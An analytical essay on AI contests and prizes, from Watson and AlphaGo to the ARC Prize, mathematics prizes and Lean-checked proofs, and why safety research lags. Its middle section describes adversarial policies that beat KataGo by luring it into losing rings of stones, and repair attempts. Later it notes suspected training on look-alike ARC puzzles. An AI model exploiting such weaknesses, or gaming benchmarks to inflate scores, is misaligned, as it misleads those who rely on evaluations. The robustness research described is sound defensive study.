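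The races also left some people too optimistic, so pitting machines against machines does not fully solve the problem. But Watson's history in medicine fits Lanier's complaint well. IBM's managers and customers expected a quiz champion to become a medical expert, and journalists encouraged them. A writer in Fortune (2017) admitted to being among those who had oversold AI. How much the show was to blame is less clear, because IBM had a commercial reason to exaggerate and, if Ferrucci remembers correctly, its executives had already heard the truth from him, the person best placed to know it.

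There is much less evidence that the quiz misdirected research, and Lanier said he was not criticising the team's work. Before the project, four people at IBM spent six years on a question-answering system for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that gave entrants a week to answer 500 questions and did not make a system's confidence in its answers a main part of the score. The quiz brought in five times as many people and forced them to work on confidence. In the earlier model's terms, the rules moved part of reliability from unmeasured to measured work.

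The results also carried over to other questions, which counts against Shieber's prediction that restricted tests reward only tricks. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University spent a few weeks adapting DeepQA to the TREC questions. Its accuracy rose from about 35% to more than 60%, while two systems built for TREC had scored below 50%. This was a single experiment by the system's developers, though, and the TREC questions were also factual and mostly simpler than the Jeopardy! clues.

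Within a decade, neural networks that learned from raw text had displaced systems like DeepQA, which combined a hundred separate techniques. Hardly anyone working on language expected this in 2007, when the team settled on DeepQA's architecture, so the quiz probably did not pull IBM's researchers away from a better idea they already had. Having a famous brand to sell may have made IBM slower to change course later, but nobody has shown that it did.

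## AlphaGo and the weaknesses found later

Go was the obvious next target after chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. The rules are exact, there is a clear winner, and outsiders can judge a beaten player's strength by professional rank. But full search, which had won at chess, was hopeless in Go, whose game tree has roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), an essay by a Cornell University lecturer. Unfinished games are also hard to score, because all stones are alike and the safety of one group may depend on stones across the board.

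The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki had offered money for a Go program since the mid-1980s. His foundation promised NT$40 million, more than $1 million at the time, for one that could beat a professional on equal terms. It also offered smaller prizes for beating young amateurs with a head start of extra stones placed before the game began, and the prizes grew as the head start shrank. In 1997 a program called Handtalk won NT$250,000 by beating three players aged 11 to 13 with an 11-stone head start. No program had won with nine stones when the offer expired in 2000.

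Ing's series of prizes kept the next goal just beyond what was possible, as Shieber thought a prize should, but it did not produce a strong program. Monte Carlo tree search, the idea that moved computer Go forward, arrived in 2006, after the offer had expired. If the offer had stayed open, AlphaGo would probably have won the prize in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to nil.

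### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo mostly from existing methods. One part, the *policy network*, took the board as input, much as an image classifier takes a photograph, and gave a probability for each possible move. DeepMind first trained it to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. This version won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of amateur strength.

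DeepMind then had the network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, DeepMind adjusted the network to make its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. This is *self-play*, a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. The new version beat Pachi 85% of the time.

A second network, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind had the improved policy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the network to predict the game's result from that position.

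Monte Carlo tree search combined the two. The program made many passes down the tree of possible moves, and at each step took the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c·P*·√*N*/(1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average chance of winning found in earlier passes through the move, and *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move. *N* counts the passes through the current position, *n* counts those that took this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly, and shrinks as the program tries them.

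Suppose that *c* is 1 and the program has made 100 passes. It has tried move A, with *P* = 0.5, 80 times, and the average estimated chance of winning is 0.52. It has tried move B, with *P* = 0.05, 20 times, and the average is 0.57. A scores 0.52 + 0.06 = 0.58 and B scores 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59, so the next pass goes through B, even though the policy network gave it a tenth of A's probability. At the end of each pass, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game and updated *Q* along the path. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

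### The match in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. Many experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. Google put up the $1 million purse and gave it to charity when its program won, while Lee received $170,000. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched. As with Deep Blue, the company was paying for publicity, and there was no outside prize.

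AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators. Its engineers found that the policy network had put the odds of a human playing it at one in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search had selected it anyway. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he played a move that the network had rated about as unlikely, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo made the mistake on move 79 but that its estimate of its chances did not reflect this until about move 87.

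The loss was a hint that AlphaGo could badly misjudge a position and stay confident. But it was AlphaGo's only loss in five games, and a later version won 60 online games in a row against professionals. In May 2017 that version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

### What followed the match

In July 2017, less than eight weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, called the defeat China's "Sputnik moment". But the defeat probably did not prompt the plan. A government is unlikely to write such a plan in eight weeks, Chinese policy had listed AI as a priority in 2015, and ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016.

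The 2016 match in Seoul is a more likely cause, and two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that it had helped bring new money into the field. The match probably led officials to act faster and spend more on something they already intended to do. Even that is hard to establish, because American government reports on AI in late 2016 also encouraged faster action and more spending.

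AlphaGo's effect on research is similarly hard to isolate. Reinforcement learning grew quickly after 2016, and by 2019 DeepMind and OpenAI had used self-play on a huge scale to beat professionals at video games. But the number of papers on the subject had been climbing since the 1990s, and DeepMind's Atari-playing program had drawn in newcomers from 2013. Some of the new work was on safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, a method developers later used to make chatbots follow instructions. Dean lists other uses of AlphaGo's methods, including improving YouTube's video compression by about 4% and results on problems such as chip layout and sorting by 5–30%.

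DeepMind's best-known later success was AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news retrospective, presents AlphaFold as an extension of AlphaGo's self-play. Dean thinks AlphaFold did not inherit AlphaGo's ideas. She is right about the method, since AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out.

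AlphaFold's connection to AlphaGo was mainly through people and ambition. Hassabis has said that the AlphaFold project began soon after the team returned from Seoul. Protein structure prediction also had a public contest, CASP, which offered no prize money. Every two years since 1994, its organisers had asked research groups to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold came top in 2018 and 2020.

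### Beating programs that no human could beat

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but it published the methods, and others used them to build their own programs. The strongest public one is KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play, and its strength depends on how many *visits*, or passes of the search, it makes before each move. Recent versions are superhuman with just 64 visits per move.

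Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Most of them worked at the University of California, Berkeley, or at FAR AI, a safety research non-profit. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see inside the network.

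The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training had taken. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule, were:

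| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but searching 10 million visits per move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

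The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned its strategy from its game records. Without computer help, he then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people repeated the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, all strong programs. DeepMind's Finbarr Timbers and colleagues had separately trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 search visits.

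This was a surprise because Go had seemed well suited to producing robust programs. In idealised self-play, a program keeps playing opponents that exploit its mistakes until it has none left. In practice, KataGo played only opponents with the same style as its own, and apparently none of them made rings that would have trained it to avoid the danger.

A longer match would probably not have exposed the flaw, because Lee was trying to play good Go, and no good player tries to capture a ring of stones that a competent opponent would easily save. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw in that time. The 3/*n* rule for driverless cars assumes that future trials resemble past ones, which is not true when an opponent is looking for the exception. Nobody can test whether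 AlphaGo had the same flaw, but it probably did, because programs built in much the same way do.

KataGo's public availability also helped researchers find the flaw. Wu had published networks from every stage of its training, so they could start their attacker on weak versions and work up to stronger ones. Few other AI systems of the time were so capable and so open to inspection. Because KataGo was far stronger than any human, the researchers could rule out a general lack of ability as the cause of its collapse. They did the work more than six years after the Seoul match because they wanted to know how strong systems fail, and nobody had offered them a prize for it. Some AI companies now pay outsiders to look for faults in their chatbots.

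### Attempts to repair the flaw

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a repaired version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defenses. For one, they spent nine rounds training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up a picture of the board from small patches, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new attacker against each defense.

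| Repair | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of the rules against repeating a position. The other attackers used variations on the ring that would be no harder for a human to handle. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round repair took less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

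The repairs made attacks take more computing, and defending against any one known attack took little, but KataGo still failed when the attacker could adapt. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more kinds of attack, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The nine-round repair also spent 18% of its training games on the attacker. Wu had spent a far smaller share because he cared more about how well KataGo played normal Go. Games spent on rare attacks could not be used to improve the strength that users and tournaments notice, so *k* in the earlier model was positive here.

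Another group combined the two types of network. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attacker from about 70% to about 24%. This result covers only an attack that already existed, and Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable.

By late 2026 no repair appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker. The weakness of self-play also extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained attackers that could forbid some of an opponent's moves in simple poker and other small games. In one family of poker games, attackers that chose which moves to forbid did 2.2 times as much damage as random forbidding when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. More training did not help the victims recover. This is a harsher test than the one KataGo failed, because a real poker player cannot forbid an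 opponent's moves.

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in South Korea, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result an encouraging sign of human ability. But Shin started two stones ahead, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. He won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). His prize was 250 million won and a car. Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew about the ring, had beaten an earlier version while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

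## ARC Prize and the mathematics prizes

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle follows a rule that appears in none of the others. Chess and Go programs had become superhuman through years of work on a single game, and he meant the puzzles to make that kind of preparation useless. They were his first attempt to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had defined as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and solve problems that a system's makers had not prepared it for. Since 2024 the ARC Prize has offered large sums for solving these puzzles and their successors.

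### The puzzles and the rules

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Here is an invented example, smaller than the real ones, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty square:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
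0 2 0  →  0 2 0     0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 4  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0     3 0 0     3 0 0     5 0 0
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     3 0 0     0 0 0
```

The first example alone could mean that a coloured square fills its whole column or that it only runs down to the bottom edge. The second example shows that it only runs down, because the square above the 3 stays empty. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 4, 5 0 4 and 5 0 4. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, prompted directly, scored 0% on a public set.

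*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the first big contest. The grand prize was for solving 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. Entrants sent their programs to the contest website Kaggle, which ran each one for up to 12 hours on a single graphics chip with no internet connection. This was about $10 worth of computing, so nobody could win by buying more machines, something McCarthy had wanted to prevent in chess. Winners also had to publish their code. A team called MindsAI got the highest score, 55.5%, but won nothing because it kept its code private.

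| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, which takes people about ten times as long |
| Total purse | over $1 million | $1 million |
| Grand prize | $600,000 for 85% | $700,000 for 85% |
| Hardware per entry | one P100 graphics chip | four L4 graphics chips |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 |
| Best score with published code | 53.5% | 24.0% |

Nobody won either grand prize. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that the contest was for individual researchers and small teams, but a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA came first in 2025 and received $25,000. The best paper won $50,000. It described a network that solved 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with only 7 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a commercial language model has. Unusually for an inducement prize, the judges could reward an idea that had not yet produced a high score.

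The 2026 prizes totalled $2 million, and the organisers changed the rules to get more code published. Entrants now had to publish before they received an official score, so a team could no longer claim a record while keeping its method secret, as MindsAI had done. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* also set aside $75,000 for teams that published their work at two dates during the contest. Wright had complained that rivals in a race hide their intermediate findings, and these payments give them a reason to share those findings.

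### Start-ups that changed their plans

Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop had expected academics and large companies to pay more attention to the puzzles, and were surprised when well-funded start-ups changed their research plans to work on them. By the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve the benchmark, including Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica.

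This is the best direct evidence that an AI contest shifted the work of whole organisations, not just of a few individuals like Levandowski. It comes from the sponsor, who had reason to want it to be true. But Tufa Labs won a trial round of the next contest in August 2025, and Symbolica built a system for that contest too, so at least two of the four start-ups kept working on the contests. Chollet and colleagues do not say what the start-ups stopped doing, and nothing suggests that it was safety work.

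Money seems to have mattered little to entrants, who were probably drawn by public recognition for winning, as at the Victorian farm shows. The first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The 2024 contest offered more than fifty times as much and drew about 57% more teams. Chollet and colleagues also thought that their smaller prizes would not persuade companies with venture capital to share code.

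Scores rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months during the 2024 contest, after four years of slow progress, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research, credits the prize. The main new method was to adjust a language model briefly on each puzzle's examples before it answered. But MindsAI had been doing this since 2023, when the prizes were small, and language models were also improving. The contest probably made the method spread faster, because other teams had to publish their versions.

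Large laboratories also tested their models on ARC outside the contest. In December 2024, a month after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a similar hidden set of tasks, above the grand prize threshold. It could not have won, because it used far more computing than the contest allowed and OpenAI did not publish the model. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores during 2025 in the documents they publish with new models. None of them could win the prize money, but customers and rivals could compare their scores.

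### Preparing for a test nobody has seen

Keeping the test puzzles secret protected them less than Chollet had hoped. The first four contests used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and the organisers had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the answers. ARC-AGI-2 instead used one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final result. When the organisers pooled the entries from 2020, they found that 49 of the original 100 puzzles had each been solved by at least one team's program, and that all the successful programs worked by trying huge numbers of simple rules. Nearly half the puzzles therefore did not need the kind of reasoning they were supposed to test.

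A richer competitor can also ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, then check the solutions automatically, train on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times until few hidden puzzles look new. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with both sets of puzzles, though they cannot say whether it was deliberate. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

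In March 2026 the organisers replaced the puzzles with small video games. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a square, and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the goal is. The games in the hidden sets are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores

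min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

for that level, and nothing for a level it does not finish. The fifth and last level of a game counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a system finishes the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the person on each. It scores 0.25 on each of those levels, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10%. If it had been as efficient as the person, it would have scored 40%.

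The organisers say that humans score 100%. They asked ten members of the public to try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the figure means that some people can beat each game at the first attempt, not that a typical person would. The human standard for efficiency, *h*, is also a good performance, taken from the better half of those who finished the level.

### From under 1% to 100%

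At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), which quotes ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

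The organisers had a good reason to insist on a standard setup. Before the launch they hired researchers to build *harnesses*, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools, using three of the public games. They then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On one game Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while on another it scored 0% either way. Some of the skill had come from the people who wrote the harness. The same is true of Astra's 100% if the adaptation carried any knowledge about the games, but not if it only helped the model keep track of what it had done.

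The standard scores are the better guide to generality, and they are impressive. Astra's 70.3% is what a system would get if it finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human standard. A system that matched people on the first four levels of every game but never finished the fifth would get a similar score, 66.7%, so the total does not show whether Astra used slightly too many actions or failed to finish some levels. Either way, it was learning unfamiliar games without instructions, which no model could do in March. Some of the improvement may come from training on invented games of the same kind. The organisers said at the launch that they would try to discount such gains, but they have no sure way to detect them.

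Competition among the laboratories produced these scores, and the prize money had almost nothing to do with them. The $700,000 grand prize for reaching 100% on ARC-AGI-3 was open only to programs that run without the internet and whose makers publish the code, so a model that runs on OpenAI's servers could not enter. The public benchmark may still have influenced what the laboratories trained for, since they had been advertising their scores for more than a year, but they also had strong commercial reasons to want models that can navigate unfamiliar software.

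The 2025 report listed alignment among the abilities the games would require, but the finished benchmark measures only exploring, modelling the game, choosing a goal, and planning. A player that guesses the goal and reaches it quickly gets full marks. That is reasonable in a game where nothing else is at stake, but the score doesn't measure how a system would behave if a faster route to the goal did some damage.

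### Money for mathematics

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize resembles the ARC Prize. The trading firm XTX Markets set it up in 2023 with $10 million, half of it for the first openly shared model to perform at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Smaller prizes go to teams that compete on Kaggle to solve new problems with limited computing power. The winners solved 29 of 50 problems in 2024 and 34 of 50 in 2025. Every answer in these preliminary rounds is a whole number, so a computer can mark it, but a lucky guess scores as much as a sound argument. The Olympiad itself requires full proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached its gold standard with models they did not release, so laboratories had again reached a prize's target without competing for it.

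The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems since 2000. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In May, Howlett (2026) wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was trying to solve it despite the prize. The sum is small for a problem that might take a whole career and still go unsolved, and mathematicians had no promising approach. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's models.

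Companies do not seem to need prize money to work on such problems. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The Clay Institute offered no prize for this conjecture. Both companies were pursuing a challenge target, and a famous theorem is about as easy to recognize as a result can be.

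### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing exact mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from a few standard axioms, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. A judge therefore does not need to know who or what wrote the proof, or to trust them.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, is a good example. It concerns functions that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's *influence* is how much flipping it changes the result on average. The conjecture says that if the function is a polynomial of low degree and its value varies a good deal from input to input, then at least one bit must have a sizeable influence. The condition on degree matters because the result of a majority vote among 101 bits also varies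 a good deal, yet any one bit decides it only about 8% of the time. The polynomial for that vote has degree 101.

Polynomials matter here because if a quantum program reads its input *T* times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary program can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. A quantum computer would then be unable to answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary one.

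Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted proof from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 David Turturean found a correct one, using a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean has checked it. Because the theorem covers every polynomial and any number of bits, the checked proof demonstrates both the capability and its reliability, with no rare case left in which the theorem might fail. Stanley's win in the desert, by contrast, showed what the car could do once, and its failure rate still had to be measured over millions of miles.

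A very unreliable system can still find a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, the chance that 300 attempts produce at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A lucky success does no harm here, because the checker discards the failures and nobody has to depend on the system's next attempt. The sponsor of the driverless races, by contrast, had to worry that one of 23 unreliable cars might finish by luck.

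People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If a mistaken definition makes the statement trivial, Lean will accept a trivial proof. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of the Clay problems written in Lean, accepts only proofs with no gaps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. It also warns that its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem are incomplete, so a proof of either version would not count.

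### The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay rules

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17.4 million lines of Lean, which Aaronson (2026) discussed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library announced that they had full confidence in it. He published no version for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the real figure was 60,000. He also thought most of it was probably unnecessary.

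The proof is correct, but the Clay Institute cannot pay for it yet. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), four things have to happen first:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide standing, or another outlet that the institute approves, publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass.
3. Mathematicians around the world come to accept it, which the institute judges partly by how many independent articles and conferences discuss it.
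4. A committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, examines it and reports to the institute.

The institute may relax its standards for where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, so a Lean certificate should help. The two-year wait after publication would still apply. If a journal published a readable proof in the spring of 2027, the earliest possible award would be in the spring of 2029, unless the institute used its power to change the rules. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that the proof had been formally verified and gave no sign of wanting to hurry. It said that its principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

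Deciding who deserves credit will be harder than deciding whether the proof is correct. The rules let the institute give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers, or include someone whose earlier published insight was crucial, but they do not mention AI. Alpöge and others at Anthropic could have a claim. So could the mathematicians whose ideas the proof uses, if those ideas can be identified in its 17.4 million lines. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, said the announcement forced him to release his own proof early.

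Although a computer can now establish correctness in a day, the two-year wait protects a proof's value as an explanation, which Lean does not measure. Mathematicians want a proof to teach them why a statement is true and to give them methods for other problems. In the earlier model's terms, correctness is now measured work and explanation is unmeasured, and a company racing to be first has little reason to spend time on explanation. One of the 372 solutions OpenAI released proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. She told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was ["so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help"](Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*).

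The Clay prizes reward both correctness and understanding, much as the refrigerator contest paid for refrigerators sold and not just for a good prototype. The Clay institute published its conditions long before anyone met them, whereas Harrison's judges asked for copies of his watch only after he had passed his trial. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof lacked an explanation, which other people supplied without a prize. Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the proof with help from Anthropic's public models, and *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) sets it out in four main steps. Neither company paid them, and they do not plan to submit the paper to a journal.

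### Why this does not work for behaviour

A Lean certificate verifies only the proof, not the system that found it. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still give bad medical advice or delete the wrong file, however many other theorems it had proved correctly.

Checking behaviour in the same way would require an exact definition of good behaviour. For the airline refund agent in the first section, an engineer can write the rule that no refund may exceed the fare, and can prove that the payment software enforces it whatever amount the agent submits. Nobody knows how to write a formula for treating a confused passenger fairly, or for doing what the airline meant rather than following its manual literally. Mathematicians already have difficulty with a few definitions in the Hodge conjecture, and defining good behaviour is much harder because the definitions would have to cover people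 and everything they might want.

Even with a perfect definition, the proof would have to cover every message a customer could send and every state of the airline's database. Unlike a polynomial, the world an agent works in is not completely specified by a formula. A network with billions of adjustable numbers is also too large and irregular for anyone to prove much about its behavior.

Failures also have different consequences. When a system produces 299 bad proofs and one good one, the mathematician loses some computing time. An agent's mistakes take effect as it works, so an airline would discover 299 wrong refunds after it had already paid them. A sponsor can therefore let a program judge a mathematics contest, and even some narrow safety properties of software, but for most of what people mean by safe behaviour, judges have to sample cases and estimate how often the system fails.

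## Other reasons capabilities outrun safety research

Safety research would be held back even without prizes, because nobody can mark safe behaviour the way a computer can mark a mathematics contest. Customers, investors and the way AI researchers judge one another's papers also influence what laboratories work on. Prizes are to blame only for the part of the gap between capabilities and safety research that these other causes don't explain.

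### How much research goes to safety

Safety research has grown fast in the same years that AI prizes have multiplied. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted the 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva used a language model to pick out, from titles and abstracts, the papers mainly about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Research on the reliability of narrower systems went into a separate category. When a model from another company repeated the sorting on a sample, the two models agreed on 98% of the first pass and 85% of a stricter second pass.

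*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes a similar count that covers three of the same conferences but extends into 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time staff.

| | What it covers | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, two conferences only) |
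| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025), of whom 600 do technical work |

Silva's 6.4% is 1,282 papers, against 34 in 2020. The number of other papers at the same conferences did not quite triple.

Both paper counts are rough. Each relied on a DeepSeek model, so they may share mistakes, and neither includes the blog posts, preprints and company reports where much safety work appears. The counts may also be too high, because some authors probably now describe their work as safety research when they would once have called it something else.

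Most of the growth in safety research comes from outside the specialist safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the researchers' list. Ordinary machine-learning researchers have therefore been moving towards safety, and although contests might have slowed that move, they did not reverse it.

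Safety still makes up a smaller share of AI research than some scientists want. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to a third. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a model classify the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He was surprised to find that safety's share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, and that laboratories don't publish most of their work on improving language models. A company could therefore publish mostly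 safety research and still spend nearly all its money on capabilities.

### Prize money and laboratory budgets

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize ($10 million), the seven Clay prizes ($7 million), DARPA's three races ($6.5 million) and the first three years of the ARC Prize (about $4 million) together offered about $28 million, which would cover 13 hours of OpenAI's spending at $52 million a day. Other contests would raise the total, but ten times as much money would still cover less than six days.

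Contests attract more spending than they pay out. Kudymowa and colleagues found spending of up to 50 times the prize money. At that ratio, the $2 million ARC Prize for 2026 would attract $100 million of spending. That equals two days of OpenAI's budget, which is too little to explain what a large laboratory works on.

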